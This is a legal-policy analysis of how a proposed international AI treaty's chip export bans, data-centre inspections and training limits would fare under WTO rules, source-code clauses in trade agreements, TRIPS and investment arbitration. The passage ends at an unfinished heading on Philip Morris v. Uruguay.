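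A complete ban on chip sales to non-parties would be easier to defend under trade law if milder controls failed in practice, for example if buyers repeatedly defeated remote monitoring. If engineers could reliably monitor chips in a non-party's data centre from abroad, supervised sales would be an obvious alternative and the ban would look excessive. Evidence of a commercial motive would also weaken the case for the ban, for example if members' companies used it to win customers from non-party rivals while running the same kinds of models.

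A rights advocate might accept a ban on publishing a particular training method if there was good evidence that the method brought dangerous systems closer and that keeping it secret would delay them. General warnings about AI would not justify monitoring every researcher's employment. Torture would be unacceptable however strong the evidence of danger, because an absolute right cannot be weighed against other interests.

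For developing countries, the terms of membership may matter more than further research on risk. A treaty that gave new members chips, computing time and votes would address much of the complaint, and providing these to small states for a few years would be more persuasive than promising them in the preamble. Paying for their delegates to attend would be a cheap first step, and is close to what Zambia asked for.

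The case for letting an AI treaty override existing law would be stronger if a court or WTO panel struck down a control that most technical experts considered necessary. By the time of the secretariat's 2025 report, no WTO dispute had directly addressed an AI-specific regulation. If panels upheld well-designed controls, there would be less need for a clause that overrode trade law. The argument for low training limits would also weaken if models trained with far more than 10^24 operations remained harmless for many years, though this would be less reassuring to anyone who expects the danger to appear suddenly.

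## Would a ban on selling AI chips to non-members break WTO law?

A ban on selling AI chips to WTO members outside the AI treaty would almost certainly breach two basic rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on goods. It would be lawful only if one of the GATT's exceptions covered it. In the earlier example of such a ban, A's licensing office stops a shipment of a thousand H100s to a company in C, which belongs to the WTO but not to the treaty.

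Article VI of the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between members and a presumption against sales to non-parties. Ordinary chips need authorisation only when the buyer is outside the treaty. The rule for chip-making equipment is stricter. Even a sale between two members needs the consensus of the Executive Council, because a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave.

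### The two breaches

Article XI of the GATT prohibits export bans and other export restrictions, including those applied through licences. It makes an exception for temporary shortages of food and other essential products, but A is not short of chips. A's refusal would therefore breach Article XI.

Article XI does not cover export taxes, so A might tax chip exports so heavily that nobody outside the treaty would buy them. The two leading members could not easily do this, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and China gave up most export duties when it joined the WTO in 2001.

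A tax that applied only to outsiders would also breach Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule. A government that gives an advantage to a product bound for one country must immediately and unconditionally give the same advantage to the like product bound for any WTO member. An H100 is the same chip whether it goes to B or to C, so if A approves the sale to B and refuses the sale to C because only B has joined the treaty, A breaches Article I as well as Article XI.

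A deal between two governments gives them little protection against a complaint from a third, as an older dispute over chips shows. In 1986 Japan promised the United States that it would stop Japanese companies from selling semiconductors below cost, including in other countries. The Japanese government monitored prices and pressured the companies without issuing a binding order. The European Economic Community complained, and in 1988 a GATT panel found that the system restricted exports contrary to Article XI.

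### The exception for human life

Article XX(b) of the GATT allows measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". To decide whether a measure is necessary, a panel weighs the importance of the aim, the measure's contribution to it and the damage to trade. It then compares the measure with any milder alternatives that the complaining state proposes.

A would have a strong argument that its aim is important. In 2001 the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of appeal, upheld a French ban on asbestos and treated protecting life as an aim of the highest importance. It also accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a view held by a minority of qualified scientists. That would help A, because researchers disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is.

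Asbestos had already killed people, however, while A would be trying to prevent something that has never happened. In a 2007 dispute over Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body allowed governments to show that a measure contributes to its goal through projections, or through reasoning from hypotheses that they had tested against evidence. A would therefore not have to wait for a disaster, but it would need more than expert alarm. Scher and colleagues cite two estimates of the chance of catastrophe, 20 percent from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They also concede that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and C's lawyers would certainly use that concession against the ban.

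C would probably offer to accept monitoring of the chips as a milder alternative. An alternative counts only if it is reasonably available, and remote monitoring may not be. Scher and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop, plus time to build new chips or retrofit old ones. Human inspectors are available now, and the draft already relies on them inside member states. If C agreed to admit them, A would struggle to explain why it still had to refuse the sale.

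A could point out that the ban does not cut C off from computing altogether, because the draft still lets companies in C rent chips in members' data centres, where the treaty body can monitor how they use them. This would help A argue that the ban does less damage to trade, though C could answer that renting leaves it dependent on foreign providers who can end the rental.

The restriction on ordinary chips would be much harder to defend, because a 28-nanometre washing-machine controller is no use for training AI. Scher and colleagues describe access to chips as a positive incentive to join the agreement, and C would say that withholding ordinary chips was simply pressure on states that had stayed out. A could reply that the pressure itself protects life, because each new member brings more chips under supervision. A panel might accept that argument for H100s, but for chips in household electronics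 it would probably want a closer connection between the restriction and protecting life.

### Membership or conduct

Even a necessary measure must satisfy the opening paragraph of Article XX. A government may not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or use it as a disguised restriction on trade. This test is a difficulty for the AI treaty because the AI treaty's Article VI sorts buyers by whether their government has signed.

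In the tyre case, Brazil exempted its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, because a Mercosur tribunal had ordered it to. The Appellate Body called the discrimination unjustifiable, since the tribunal's order had nothing to do with protecting health. By the same reasoning, A could not justify treating B and C differently just by saying that the AI treaty required it. It would have to show that chips were safer in B, for example because inspectors had continuous access to them there.

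In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles as the United States did. It accepted the ban's aim, but found that the United States had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries and had required all of them to adopt essentially the same programme as its own. In 2001 it approved a revised version that admitted shrimp from countries with comparably effective protection.

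A treaty body could follow the same approach by authorising sales to any non-party whose supervision matched the members' own, which the presumption of denial allows. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that, as written, is closer to this approach. States could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. If C could earn a certificate without signing the treaty, A would have a fairly good case under Article XX, because it would be judging C's conduct.

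### The security exception, limb by limb

Governments that restrict chips usually rely instead on Article XXI, the security exception, which is more generous than Article XX and lacks its opening paragraph about discrimination. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints the text of Article XXI and excerpts from the first panel report to interpret it. Some parts of Article XXI fit a chip ban much better than others.

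- **Information, XXI(a).** A could withhold secrets from a panel, such as intelligence about a data centre in C. This would help A in a lawsuit but would not justify the ban.
- **Nuclear materials, XXI(b)(i).** Negotiators listed fissionable materials in 1947 and could hardly have thought of AI chips. The equivalent clause in the 1994 agreement on services adds "fusionable" materials, so negotiators knew how to extend the list. Anyone who wants chips on it would have to extend it again.
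- **Arms and military supplies, XXI(b)(ii).** This covers weapons and other goods that someone trades "directly or indirectly" to supply a military establishment. It would protect a refusal to sell to C's army or its contractors, but a cloud company that serves banks and hospitals is a different kind of customer.
- **War or emergency, XXI(b)(iii).** This covers action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations", whatever the product.
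- **UN Charter duties, XXI(c).** This would apply if the Security Council ordered states to stop the sales.

An early dispute involving the clause on military supplies was decided in the exporting country's favour. *The 2022 U.S. Steel/Aluminum Tariff Ruling* (Alexander, 2023) describes a complaint that Czechoslovakia made in 1949 about American export licences. The United States invoked the security exception and said its controls covered only a small group of goods with military uses. The other GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with three abstentions. Article VI would cover every AI chip and every buyer in C, so A could not claim that its ban was similarly narrow. A would probably have to argue that there was an emergency.

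### What the panels decided

The first WTO ruling on the security exception came in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. After the conflict with Ukraine began in 2014, Russia stopped Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from crossing the shared border directly. Russia argued that the panel had no authority over a dispute once a government invoked the exception. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could make no findings.

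The panel rejected both arguments. Article XXI(b) lets a member take action "which it considers necessary", and the panel read those words as letting a member judge whether its action is necessary, but not whether one of the listed situations exists. The list would have no purpose if each government could decide that for itself. The negotiating record supported this reading. In 1947 an American delegate warned that an exception for anything touching on security "would permit anything under the sun".

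The panel's test has several steps:

1. An emergency in international relations must exist as an objective fact.
2. The government must have acted during it.
3. The government must identify, in good faith, the essential security interests at stake, and explain them more fully the further the situation is from armed conflict.
4. The measure must be at least plausible as protection for those interests.

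If a measure passes all four tests, the government alone decides whether it is necessary. Russia passed, although the panel called its explanation only "minimally satisfactory".

A would have little trouble justifying a ban on H100s at the later steps. The panel defined essential security interests as those relating to a state's basic functions, including protecting its population from external threats. A ban on the chips that train advanced AI is a plausible way to protect people from advanced AI. The wider ban on ordinary chips might fail even this lenient test. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but found that its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster of Qatari sports coverage had no plausible connection to protecting its essential security interests.

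In December 2022 the United States lost four cases about the tariffs it had placed on steel and aluminium in 2018. It had argued that a worldwide glut of production capacity threatened its metal industry, and thus its security. The panel did not find that the tariffs "were taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations" (quoted in AIST's *WTO Rejects Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariffs*). Later that month, in a dispute over origin labels on goods from Hong Kong, a panel looked for something close to a breakdown in relations and did not find it.

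### Is a shared danger an emergency?

The answer then depends on whether the danger from AI counts as an emergency in international relations. The 2019 panel described such an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. It added that political or economic differences qualify only if they give rise to defence, military or public order interests.

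Some of this language is broad. A trade law blogger argued in *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019) that the United States could already claim heightened tension or crisis, but admitted that this might be a minority view. The language also may not require A to have a quarrel with C itself. Alexander recounts that Ghana justified its 1961 boycott of Portuguese goods by citing the war in Angola, which it called a constant threat to peace in Africa. Nobody asked for a ruling, so the example shows only what one government thought the words could cover.

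The objections are stronger if the danger comes from the technology alone. A machine that might one day escape control is not in itself a crisis in relations between states. C may be a friendly country that simply hasn't signed the treaty. The 2019 panel cited a dictionary definition of an emergency as a situation that "arises unexpectedly and requires urgent action", whereas the AI treaty might last for decades. The American delegate's example in 1947 was the period before the United States entered the Second World War, when it rigidly controlled its exports and imports.

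The steel cases are perhaps the closest comparison. Governments widely agreed that excess capacity was a serious global problem, but the panel found no emergency. AI could be far more dangerous than surplus steel, but A would need evidence of severe international tension as well as of severe risk.

That tension could arise if C was secretly building a huge training cluster and had expelled inspectors, and its neighbours had put their forces on alert. A's refusal to sell it chips would then look much like the measures governments have traditionally defended under Article XXI. The exception would probably protect an embargo on such a state more readily than a standing ban on every non-party.

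The 2025 draft might help create the emergency. Its Article XII contemplates attacks on AI hardware in non-parties, and a credible threat of such attacks could produce latent armed conflict. The 2019 panel considered it irrelevant which state was responsible for the situation. So A might rely on tension that its own treaty had caused, although the duty of good faith gives a panel some reason to reject that defence.

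### Existing American controls

The United States began restricting chip sales to China on a large scale in October 2022, without any AI treaty. On 12 December, three days after the steel rulings, China opened WTO dispute DS615. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the complaint covers advanced computing chips, supercomputer items, chip-making equipment, and related services and technologies.

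A request for consultations is only the first stage of a WTO case. A complaining state can normally ask for a panel after sixty days, but no panel has ruled on the American chip controls. When Taiwan asked to join the consultations in January 2023, it cited its industry's 26 percent share of world semiconductor revenue in 2021. USTR replied, as it usually does, that WTO dispute settlement cannot review national security.

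China has reasons not to press for a ruling. It also restricts exports, including gallium and rare earths, and a narrow reading of Article XXI could be used against those restrictions. As a third party in the Russian case, China said the panel could review the security exception but should do so with extreme caution.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended American controls to Chinese companies that use restricted chips through data centres in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is about 758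 H100 chips at the 15,824 units per chip that Scher and colleagues give. That is about 47 times the limit for an undeclared cluster in the 2025 draft.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. It exempts qualifying sales to companies with American headquarters or parents. Data centres that already serve the restricted customers on a significant scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, says the rule should stop companies from using remote access to get round existing controls on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

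Brazil could make much the same complaint as C. It is a WTO member, it has no military conflict with the United States, and its companies now need licences that some American-owned rivals in the same city do not. The United States could respond that the panel in the Russian case accepted some transit bans at the border with Belarus because they stopped traders from evading Russia's other sanctions. If tension between the United States and China amounted to an emergency, requiring licences for Brazil could be a plausible way to keep chips from reaching Chinese users. The exemption for American companies would be harder to explain, unless the United States could show that they were less likely to divert the chips.

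The United States currently treats China as the threat, but under the 2025 draft treaty the two would be partners and C would be the non-member. The US-China rivalry, which best supports today's controls under Article XXI, would no longer explain why either country refused to sell chips to C.

### The AI treaty in a WTO courtroom

A would want the panel to consider the AI treaty itself, but in *EC – Biotech* (2006) a panel set the Cartagena Protocol aside because it did not bind every WTO member. That panel accepted that it could still consult other treaties as evidence of what words mean, much as it might use a dictionary. Koskenniemi's fragmentation study disagreed with requiring every member to be bound. On its approach, it could be enough that both states in the dispute had joined the outside treaty.

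The disagreement makes no difference to A's case. C has not joined the AI treaty, so the treaty fails both tests. The disagreement would matter if B complained, for instance because the Executive Council had refused to let A sell B chip-making equipment.

B's complaint would raise the issue that the Appellate Body faced in *Peru – Agricultural Products* in 2015. Peru had signed a trade agreement with Guatemala that allowed it to keep a variable duty on some farm imports. Guatemala challenged the duty at the WTO before the agreement took effect. Peru argued that the agreement had changed the two countries' WTO obligations to each other. The Appellate Body held that WTO law has its own procedures for waivers, amendments and regional trade agreements, and that members must use those instead of the general rule in Article 41 of the Vienna Convention.

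The ruling in the Peruvian case is less favourable to an AI treaty than the 2006 study, which accepted that some WTO members could agree to restrict trade among themselves as long as they respected everyone else's rights. After that ruling, A could not count on the AI treaty as a defence even against B, which had signed it. The treaty's members would do well to promise each other not to bring WTO complaints about measures that the treaty requires, though a WTO panel might not enforce the promise.

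A panel could still treat the treaty as evidence that A was acting in good faith, especially if 150 governments had examined the danger and accepted costly limits on their own companies. A treaty with two members and a handful of allies would be much less persuasive.

### Winning a case without a remedy

A state denied chips might win its WTO case and still not get them. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. A state that loses before a panel can still appeal, which stops the panel's report from being adopted, and without an adopted report the winner cannot get permission to retaliate.

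The United States did this with the steel rulings. On the day they were released, USTR (2022) rejected them as flawed and maintained that the WTO had no authority over such decisions. The law firm Wiley concluded in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports* that the appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely and meant the United States did not have to change its tariffs.

A study for Japan's trade ministry, METI, tracks the other complaints about the same tariffs. Canada and Mexico settled in 2019 and India in 2023. The European Union moved its case to arbitration, which both sides immediately suspended. Russia's case had still not produced a report. The governments that gained something from these disputes mostly did so by negotiating, and C could expect the same.

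C could also retaliate without permission, but that would put it in breach too. China responded to the American tariffs with its own duties, and a panel ruled against China's duties in August 2023, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*.

Governments that have agreed to use arbitrators in place of the Appellate Body can still get a final ruling in disputes with each other. They include China, the European Union, Japan and Brazil, but not the United States. If the Netherlands refused to sell Brazil a lithography machine, Brazil could pursue the case to a final ruling, but it could not do so over American chips unless the United States cooperated. The same embargo would therefore expose some treaty members to legal risk and others to almost none.

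Even a working dispute system would limit the penalty A faced. WTO remedies normally do not cover past losses, so the buyer would get no compensation for chips it could not get last year. The losing state must change its measure, or the winner may suspend trade benefits roughly equal to the trade it is losing. When Antigua beat the United States over online gambling, arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. A government that believed the chip ban prevented a catastrophe would readily accept a loss of that size, so WTO law is more likely to damage the treaty's legitimacy than to stop the embargo.

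### Lawful ways to exclude outsiders

Negotiators who want the embargo to be lawful could copy the Montreal Protocol. Its Article 4 required parties to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. The bans had some legal protection, because a non-party that could show it was complying with the controls could trade as if it had joined. But no government challenged them under the GATT, mainly because the potential complainants joined the Protocol. It is therefore a good model for drafting an AI treaty, but it provides no ruling to rely on and would help least against a large state determined to stay out.

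The trade in conflict diamonds led to a more formal solution. Under the Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, participating governments certify rough diamonds and refuse to trade them with non-participants, to stop rebel groups from funding wars with diamond sales. In May 2003 the WTO's members granted a waiver from Articles I and XI, and from Article XIII on the fair administration of restrictions, which are the provisions a chip ban would most obviously breach. The members set an end date for the waiver and have renewed it several times.

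A waiver for AI chips would face far more opposition, because a country can do without foreign diamonds more easily than without computing. The formal rules for this and the other routes would also affect C in different ways.

| Route | Formal requirement | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver of Articles I, XI and XIII | Three quarters of members, though they normally act by consensus | C cannot enforce the waived rules while the waiver lasts |
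| Official interpretation of Article XXI | Three quarters of members | C must accept the interpretation even if it voted against it |
| Amendment of Article XI, XX or XXI | Two thirds of members must accept it | It normally binds C only if C accepts it |
| Amendment of Article I | Every member must accept it | C can block it |

The United States has said it will seek an official interpretation of Article XXI. If the members agreed that each government could judge its own security needs, that interpretation would allow the chip ban. It would also allow steel tariffs and the import quotas on shoes that Sweden introduced in 1975, arguing that it needed to be able to make its own shoes in a war. A narrower interpretation, confirming that supervised AI hardware can fall within the exception, would do less damage to the rest of trade law.

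An amendment would be the most permanent solution and probably the slowest. In 2003 the WTO's members waived a patent rule so that poor countries could import cheap copies of medicines. In 2005 they approved an amendment to replace the waiver, and it took effect in 2017. An AI treaty could follow the same sequence, relying on a waiver until the amendment took effect.

All of these routes need the agreement of many governments that the embargo might hurt. Benifei considers a comprehensive WTO agreement on export controls unlikely in the near term and suggests using the WTO's regular reviews of national trade policies to examine chip restrictions. Such a review would at least force A to explain publicly why it refuses to supply C.

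### Bans on AI services and products

An AI treaty might also restrict what outsiders can sell to members. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions, rather than companies, for their oversight of AI. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export AI inputs, such as chips, to those jurisdictions.

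Unlike the chip embargo, the import ban would treat physically identical products differently. Two cars might be the same even if engineers designed one of them with AI from an uncertified country. WTO law generally compares products, so the exporting country would argue that its car was entitled to equal treatment. The shrimp dispute shows that governments can sometimes justify a ban based on how a foreign producer works, and a certificate open to every country would suit Article XX better than a membership test. But customs officers would have to trace the use of AI through entire supply chains, and a ban they could enforce only against obvious targets would soon look arbitrary.

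Domestic AI rules can raise similar questions. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds that the European Union's ban on certain AI systems may conflict with two WTO agreements. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) forbids product rules that restrict trade more than is necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting national security or human health. Members' obligations under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) depend more on what each has promised, because governments list the service sectors they open to foreign suppliers.

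In the gambling dispute, the Appellate Body treated a total ban on an online service as a quota of zero in a sector that the United States had opened. The same reasoning could apply to a treaty member that blocked access to an AI model from C, if that member had made a full commitment on the relevant computer services. The member could invoke exceptions for human life and security, which closely resemble those in the GATT. Benifei notes that much AI trade is in services, so a government that checked its AI ban only against the rules on goods would miss part of the risk.

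The GATS is weaker on exports because it has no general counterpart to Article XI that would oblige a WTO member to let its companies serve customers abroad. Scher and colleagues suggest that treaty members could, if necessary, stop non-parties from renting their chips or using their AI models over the internet. C would probably find it harder to challenge that at the WTO than a refusal to ship chips, even though losing both would leave it with far less computing power.

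## Could trade secret and investment rules block inspection of AI developers?

An AI treaty would also bring foreign inspectors into its members' data centres, where some of the developers would be foreign-owned. Under Article IV of the 2025 draft agreement, American and Chinese inspectors would check that the training code for every run that needs approval uses only techniques on the treaty body's list.

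Scher and colleagues give the code a fair amount of protection. Treaty staff see it under supervision, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building. Checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, get less protection because the government must provide them to the treaty body on request, including the final one, which is the finished model. Anyone who stole the final checkpoint could run the model without seeing the code.

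The list of techniques could also expose trade secrets. A company with a secret training method would need the treaty body to list it before a large run, and if the list were public, competitors would learn of the method.

### Source code clauses

The trade agreement clauses that restrict demands for source code, the instructions programmers write, protect only code that belongs to a person or company from another party to the agreement. The United States could therefore let Chinese inspectors examine an American developer's code without breaching these clauses. A Canadian developer training a model in Texas has more protection, because the USMCA restricts the American government's demands for its code.

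The table compares five versions of the clause. The CPTPP is a trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. Its version appears in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, and the USMCA's version appears in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023).

| Agreement | What a government may not demand | What it may still demand |
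|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Access to the code of mass-market software as a condition for its import, distribution, sale or use | Changes to the code that the law requires; access to the code of critical infrastructure software |
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Access to the code of any software, or to an algorithm expressed in it, on the same conditions | Disclosure to a regulator or court for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
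| EU–Japan, Article 8.73 | Access to code, whether or not a sale depends on it | Disclosure that a court or competition authority orders to remedy a breach of competition law |
| EU–UK, Article 207 | The same as EU–Japan | Similar disclosure in competition cases, and disclosure to regulators who protect the safety of users online |
| EU–New Zealand, Article 12.11 | Access as a condition for import, export, distribution, sale or use | Disclosure to regulators and product-testing bodies, before or after sale, to check compliance with the law |

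The CPTPP's rule against demanding source code has no express exception for inspectors, but an AI treaty would seldom need one, because the rule covers only mass-market software and developers write most training code for their own use. A demand for "all training code" might still extend to commercial software that the developer licenses from a supplier and whose source code it has never seen.

The USMCA clause is not limited to mass-market software. The Canadian developer cannot start its run, and so cannot use its code, until inspectors have seen the code. Inspection therefore looks like a condition for "use", and the American government would have to rely on the exception for regulators.

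The USMCA's exception covers a regulatory body or judicial authority "of a Party". An American agency qualifies, but a Chinese official does not, because China has not joined the USMCA. The AI treaty's own body does not qualify either. The United States might have its own agency demand the code and invite Chinese officials and the treaty body to observe. But the exception requires safeguards against unauthorised disclosure, and Canada could object that these are meant to keep code from a rival power. The United States would answer that its own law had authorised the disclosure.

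Routine access is easier to defend if it is tied to individual runs, because reviewing one run's code before the run is approved is arguably a "specific" inspection, while keeping all code permanently open to inspectors is not. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *CUSMA 2026* warns that the clause could impede AI regulation in all three countries despite the exception. No case law settles the matter. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), by the trade compliance association ICPA, had found no completed panel report on the digital trade chapter by October 2026. The chapter remains binding, although the United States declined in July to extend the agreement in its current form.

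A government might also rely on the exclusion for information it holds, which extends to measures for collecting that information. The UK government's *UK-Australia Free Trade Agreement Chapter 14* has the same exclusion. Read literally, the exclusion would cover any government demand for code, since demanding code is a way of collecting it. Article 19.16 would then have almost no effect, so a panel would probably reject that reading.

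National security is a better defence. The USMCA and the CPTPP let a party take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, and do not limit this to a list of situations as the GATT does. The EU's agreements keep a list like the GATT's, so a European government would also have to show that one of the listed situations applied.

Only governments can enforce the source code clauses, so a developer could not bring a case itself. If Canada had also joined the AI treaty, it would have little reason to sue the United States for carrying it out.

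### Do model weights count as source code?

The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", but it does not define source code. Programmers normally use "source code" to mean instructions that people write and can read. People do not write a model's weights, and they cannot tell how the model will behave by reading the weights directly.

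Under the wording of Article 19.16, a government can probably demand checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. A developer could argue that the weights are an algorithm, since they determine the steps a model takes to turn a question into an answer. But the article protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code", and developers store weights in separate files.

The developer's best reply relies on the purpose of the clause, which was to stop forced transfers of technology. Weights are among the most valuable technology an AI company owns. A panel might read an old term broadly enough to cover them, much as the arbitrators in the Belgian railway case read an 1839 right of transit to cover a modern line. ICPA found no government proposal to settle whether the clause covers weights. For now, the weights, a developer's most valuable file, have the weakest protection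 in both the trade agreements and the 2025 draft.

### The American reversals and the WTO text

On 25 October 2023, the United States stopped seeking a source code clause in e-commerce talks among 90 WTO members, according to the law firm Wiley's *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023). It also withdrew support for its own proposals on data flows and on where companies must store data. The US Trade Representative (USTR) said many countries were re-examining their approach to data and source code and needed room for that debate. Congressional leaders and industry groups objected immediately.

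Negotiators then dropped the source code provisions from the draft, the journalist D. Ravi Kanth reported when the talks ended. On 28 March 2026, 66 WTO members adopted interim arrangements for the resulting Agreement on Electronic Commerce. The factsheet in DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026) lists rules on electronic signatures, spam and customs duties, among other subjects, but none on source code. The agreement will take effect for the members that accept it once 45 have done so. The participants include China and the European Union, so two of the most important potential members of an AI treaty have backed a digital trade text that does not restrict code inspection.

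The agreement's status is unsettled. Its participants, now 67, have been unable to add it to WTO law because other members object. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a long argument in July about whether participants may use the WTO's staff and director-general to run the agreement. The United States, which stayed out, insisted that it was not a WTO agreement. National approval is also taking time. Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*, notes that Switzerland's public consultation runs until 28 January 2027.

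The United States has resumed protecting source code in bilateral deals. According to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Indonesia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including digital trade*, the 2026 agreement bars Indonesia from imposing conditions that force Americans to give access to "source code, or other proprietary knowledge". That wording is broad enough to cover model weights, so an Indonesian inspection of an American-owned data centre could breach the agreement even if weights fall outside older source code clauses.

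*Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), from the American technology industry group CCIA, counts ten such agreements, including ones with Malaysia and Taiwan. They generally let a dissatisfied government seek consultations and then act under its own law, for instance by raising tariffs. A small country that admitted inspectors would therefore have more reason to worry about the US reaction than about a legal ruling, though the United States would be unlikely to punish inspections under a treaty it was leading.

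Some of these deals also restrict a partner's other agreements. According to *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026), the United States may end its agreement with Taiwan if Taiwan makes a digital trade agreement with a "covered nation", a category in American law that includes China. An AI safety treaty is probably not a digital trade agreement, but negotiators who put chip sales and inspection rules in one text would be wise to state in it that it is not one.

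### What trade agreements say about AI itself

AI-specific clauses do little to help or hinder inspectors. Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, compared five agreements signed between 2020 and 2022 and found that their AI provisions were only 150 to 350 words long, did not define AI, and contained mostly soft commitments.

The earliest, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Singapore, Chile and New Zealand, encourages its parties to promote ethical AI frameworks and consider principles such as transparency and fairness. Australia and Singapore added information exchange and cooperation on commercial uses to their agreement. The agreement between South Korea and Singapore repeats their text on the importance of AI word for word. The United Kingdom's agreements with Singapore and New Zealand go further and refer to risk-based regulation and algorithmic transparency.

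da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, considers the UK–Singapore agreement the most comprehensive of the five, but finds that none of them addresses AI's effects on human rights. The UK–Singapore text encourages the two governments to share information about enforcement and compliance, which might help inspectors exchange methods. It gives nobody a right to enter a data centre. A company that wanted to resist an inspection would get more use out of the source code clause in a general trade agreement.

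### Trade secrets under TRIPS

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, protects trade secrets in all member states. Article 39 applies to information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Training code and unreleased weights would normally qualify.

Article 39 of the WTO's TRIPS agreement requires governments to let owners of trade secrets prevent others from disclosing, acquiring or using them without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The agreement's examples include breach of contract and breach of confidence. A regulator who reads code under a published law and keeps it confidential commits neither. Article 39 does not expressly forbid compulsory disclosure, though there is no leading WTO ruling on how much a government may demand.

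Another paragraph of Article 39 shows that the negotiators expected regulators to see secrets. When a government requires unpublished test data before approving certain new medicines or farm chemicals, it must protect the data against unfair commercial use. It must also keep the data from the public, unless disclosure is necessary to protect people or the government has taken steps to prevent unfair use. The rule doesn't cover AI models, but it is a sensible guide for the treaty body, which may publish detailed test results under Article XIII of the draft.

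A company might also argue that inspectors gain little from reading its code, because even its own programmers cannot predict from the code what a trained model will do. That is a good objection to using code review to test safety, but a weaker one to Article IV, under which inspectors read the code to find out which techniques a training run uses.

TRIPS would be most useful after a leak. If an inspector passed an American company's training method to a Chinese competitor that knew its source, China would have to give the American company a way to stop the competitor from using it. The leak would be difficult to prove, because two research teams can discover the same method independently.

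### Claims for idle chips and capped businesses

Investment treaties pose a different risk because many let a foreign investor itself take the host state to arbitration. More than 2,000 of these treaties are in force. Arbitrators usually award money rather than order a government to change its law, so they would not stop an inspection. But their awards could make an AI treaty very expensive, since a data centre with 100,000 H100s contains roughly $3 billion of hardware at 2025 prices.

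Investment treaties protect some foreign investors and not others. The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other, and the USMCA ended investor arbitration between the United States and Canada for new investments. An American company that owns chips in Poland can bring a claim under a 1990 treaty. Companies sometimes move ownership to a subsidiary in a country with a better treaty. Philip Morris put its Australian business under a Hong Kong company to bring a claim against Australia, but in 2015 arbitrators refused to hear it because the dispute was already foreseeable when the company restructured. Years of public negotiation over an AI treaty would make disputes over that treaty foreseeable too.

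The strength of a claim would depend on what the owner lost. If the Executive Council required a member to give up hardware under Article XI, a foreign owner would have a strong case for compensation. In *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000), arbitrators awarded $16 million for land that Costa Rica took for a nature reserve. They held that the environmental purpose did not reduce the compensation owed.

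Chips that stay with their owner under supervision are a harder case. The owner can still use them to run existing models, so the chips keep much of their value. Disabling them remotely for years would come much closer to a taking.

A training cap would also hurt some companies more than others. A large cloud provider could keep renting out its chips, while a start-up that had raised money for a single run of 10^25 operations might have no business left. Forced relocation would mostly cause one-off costs, but Article V gives owners of larger clusters only 120 days to move them into declared facilities. A foreign company might call that unfair treatment, especially if the government had recently promised it land and power for a new site.

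### Philip Morris v. Uruguay

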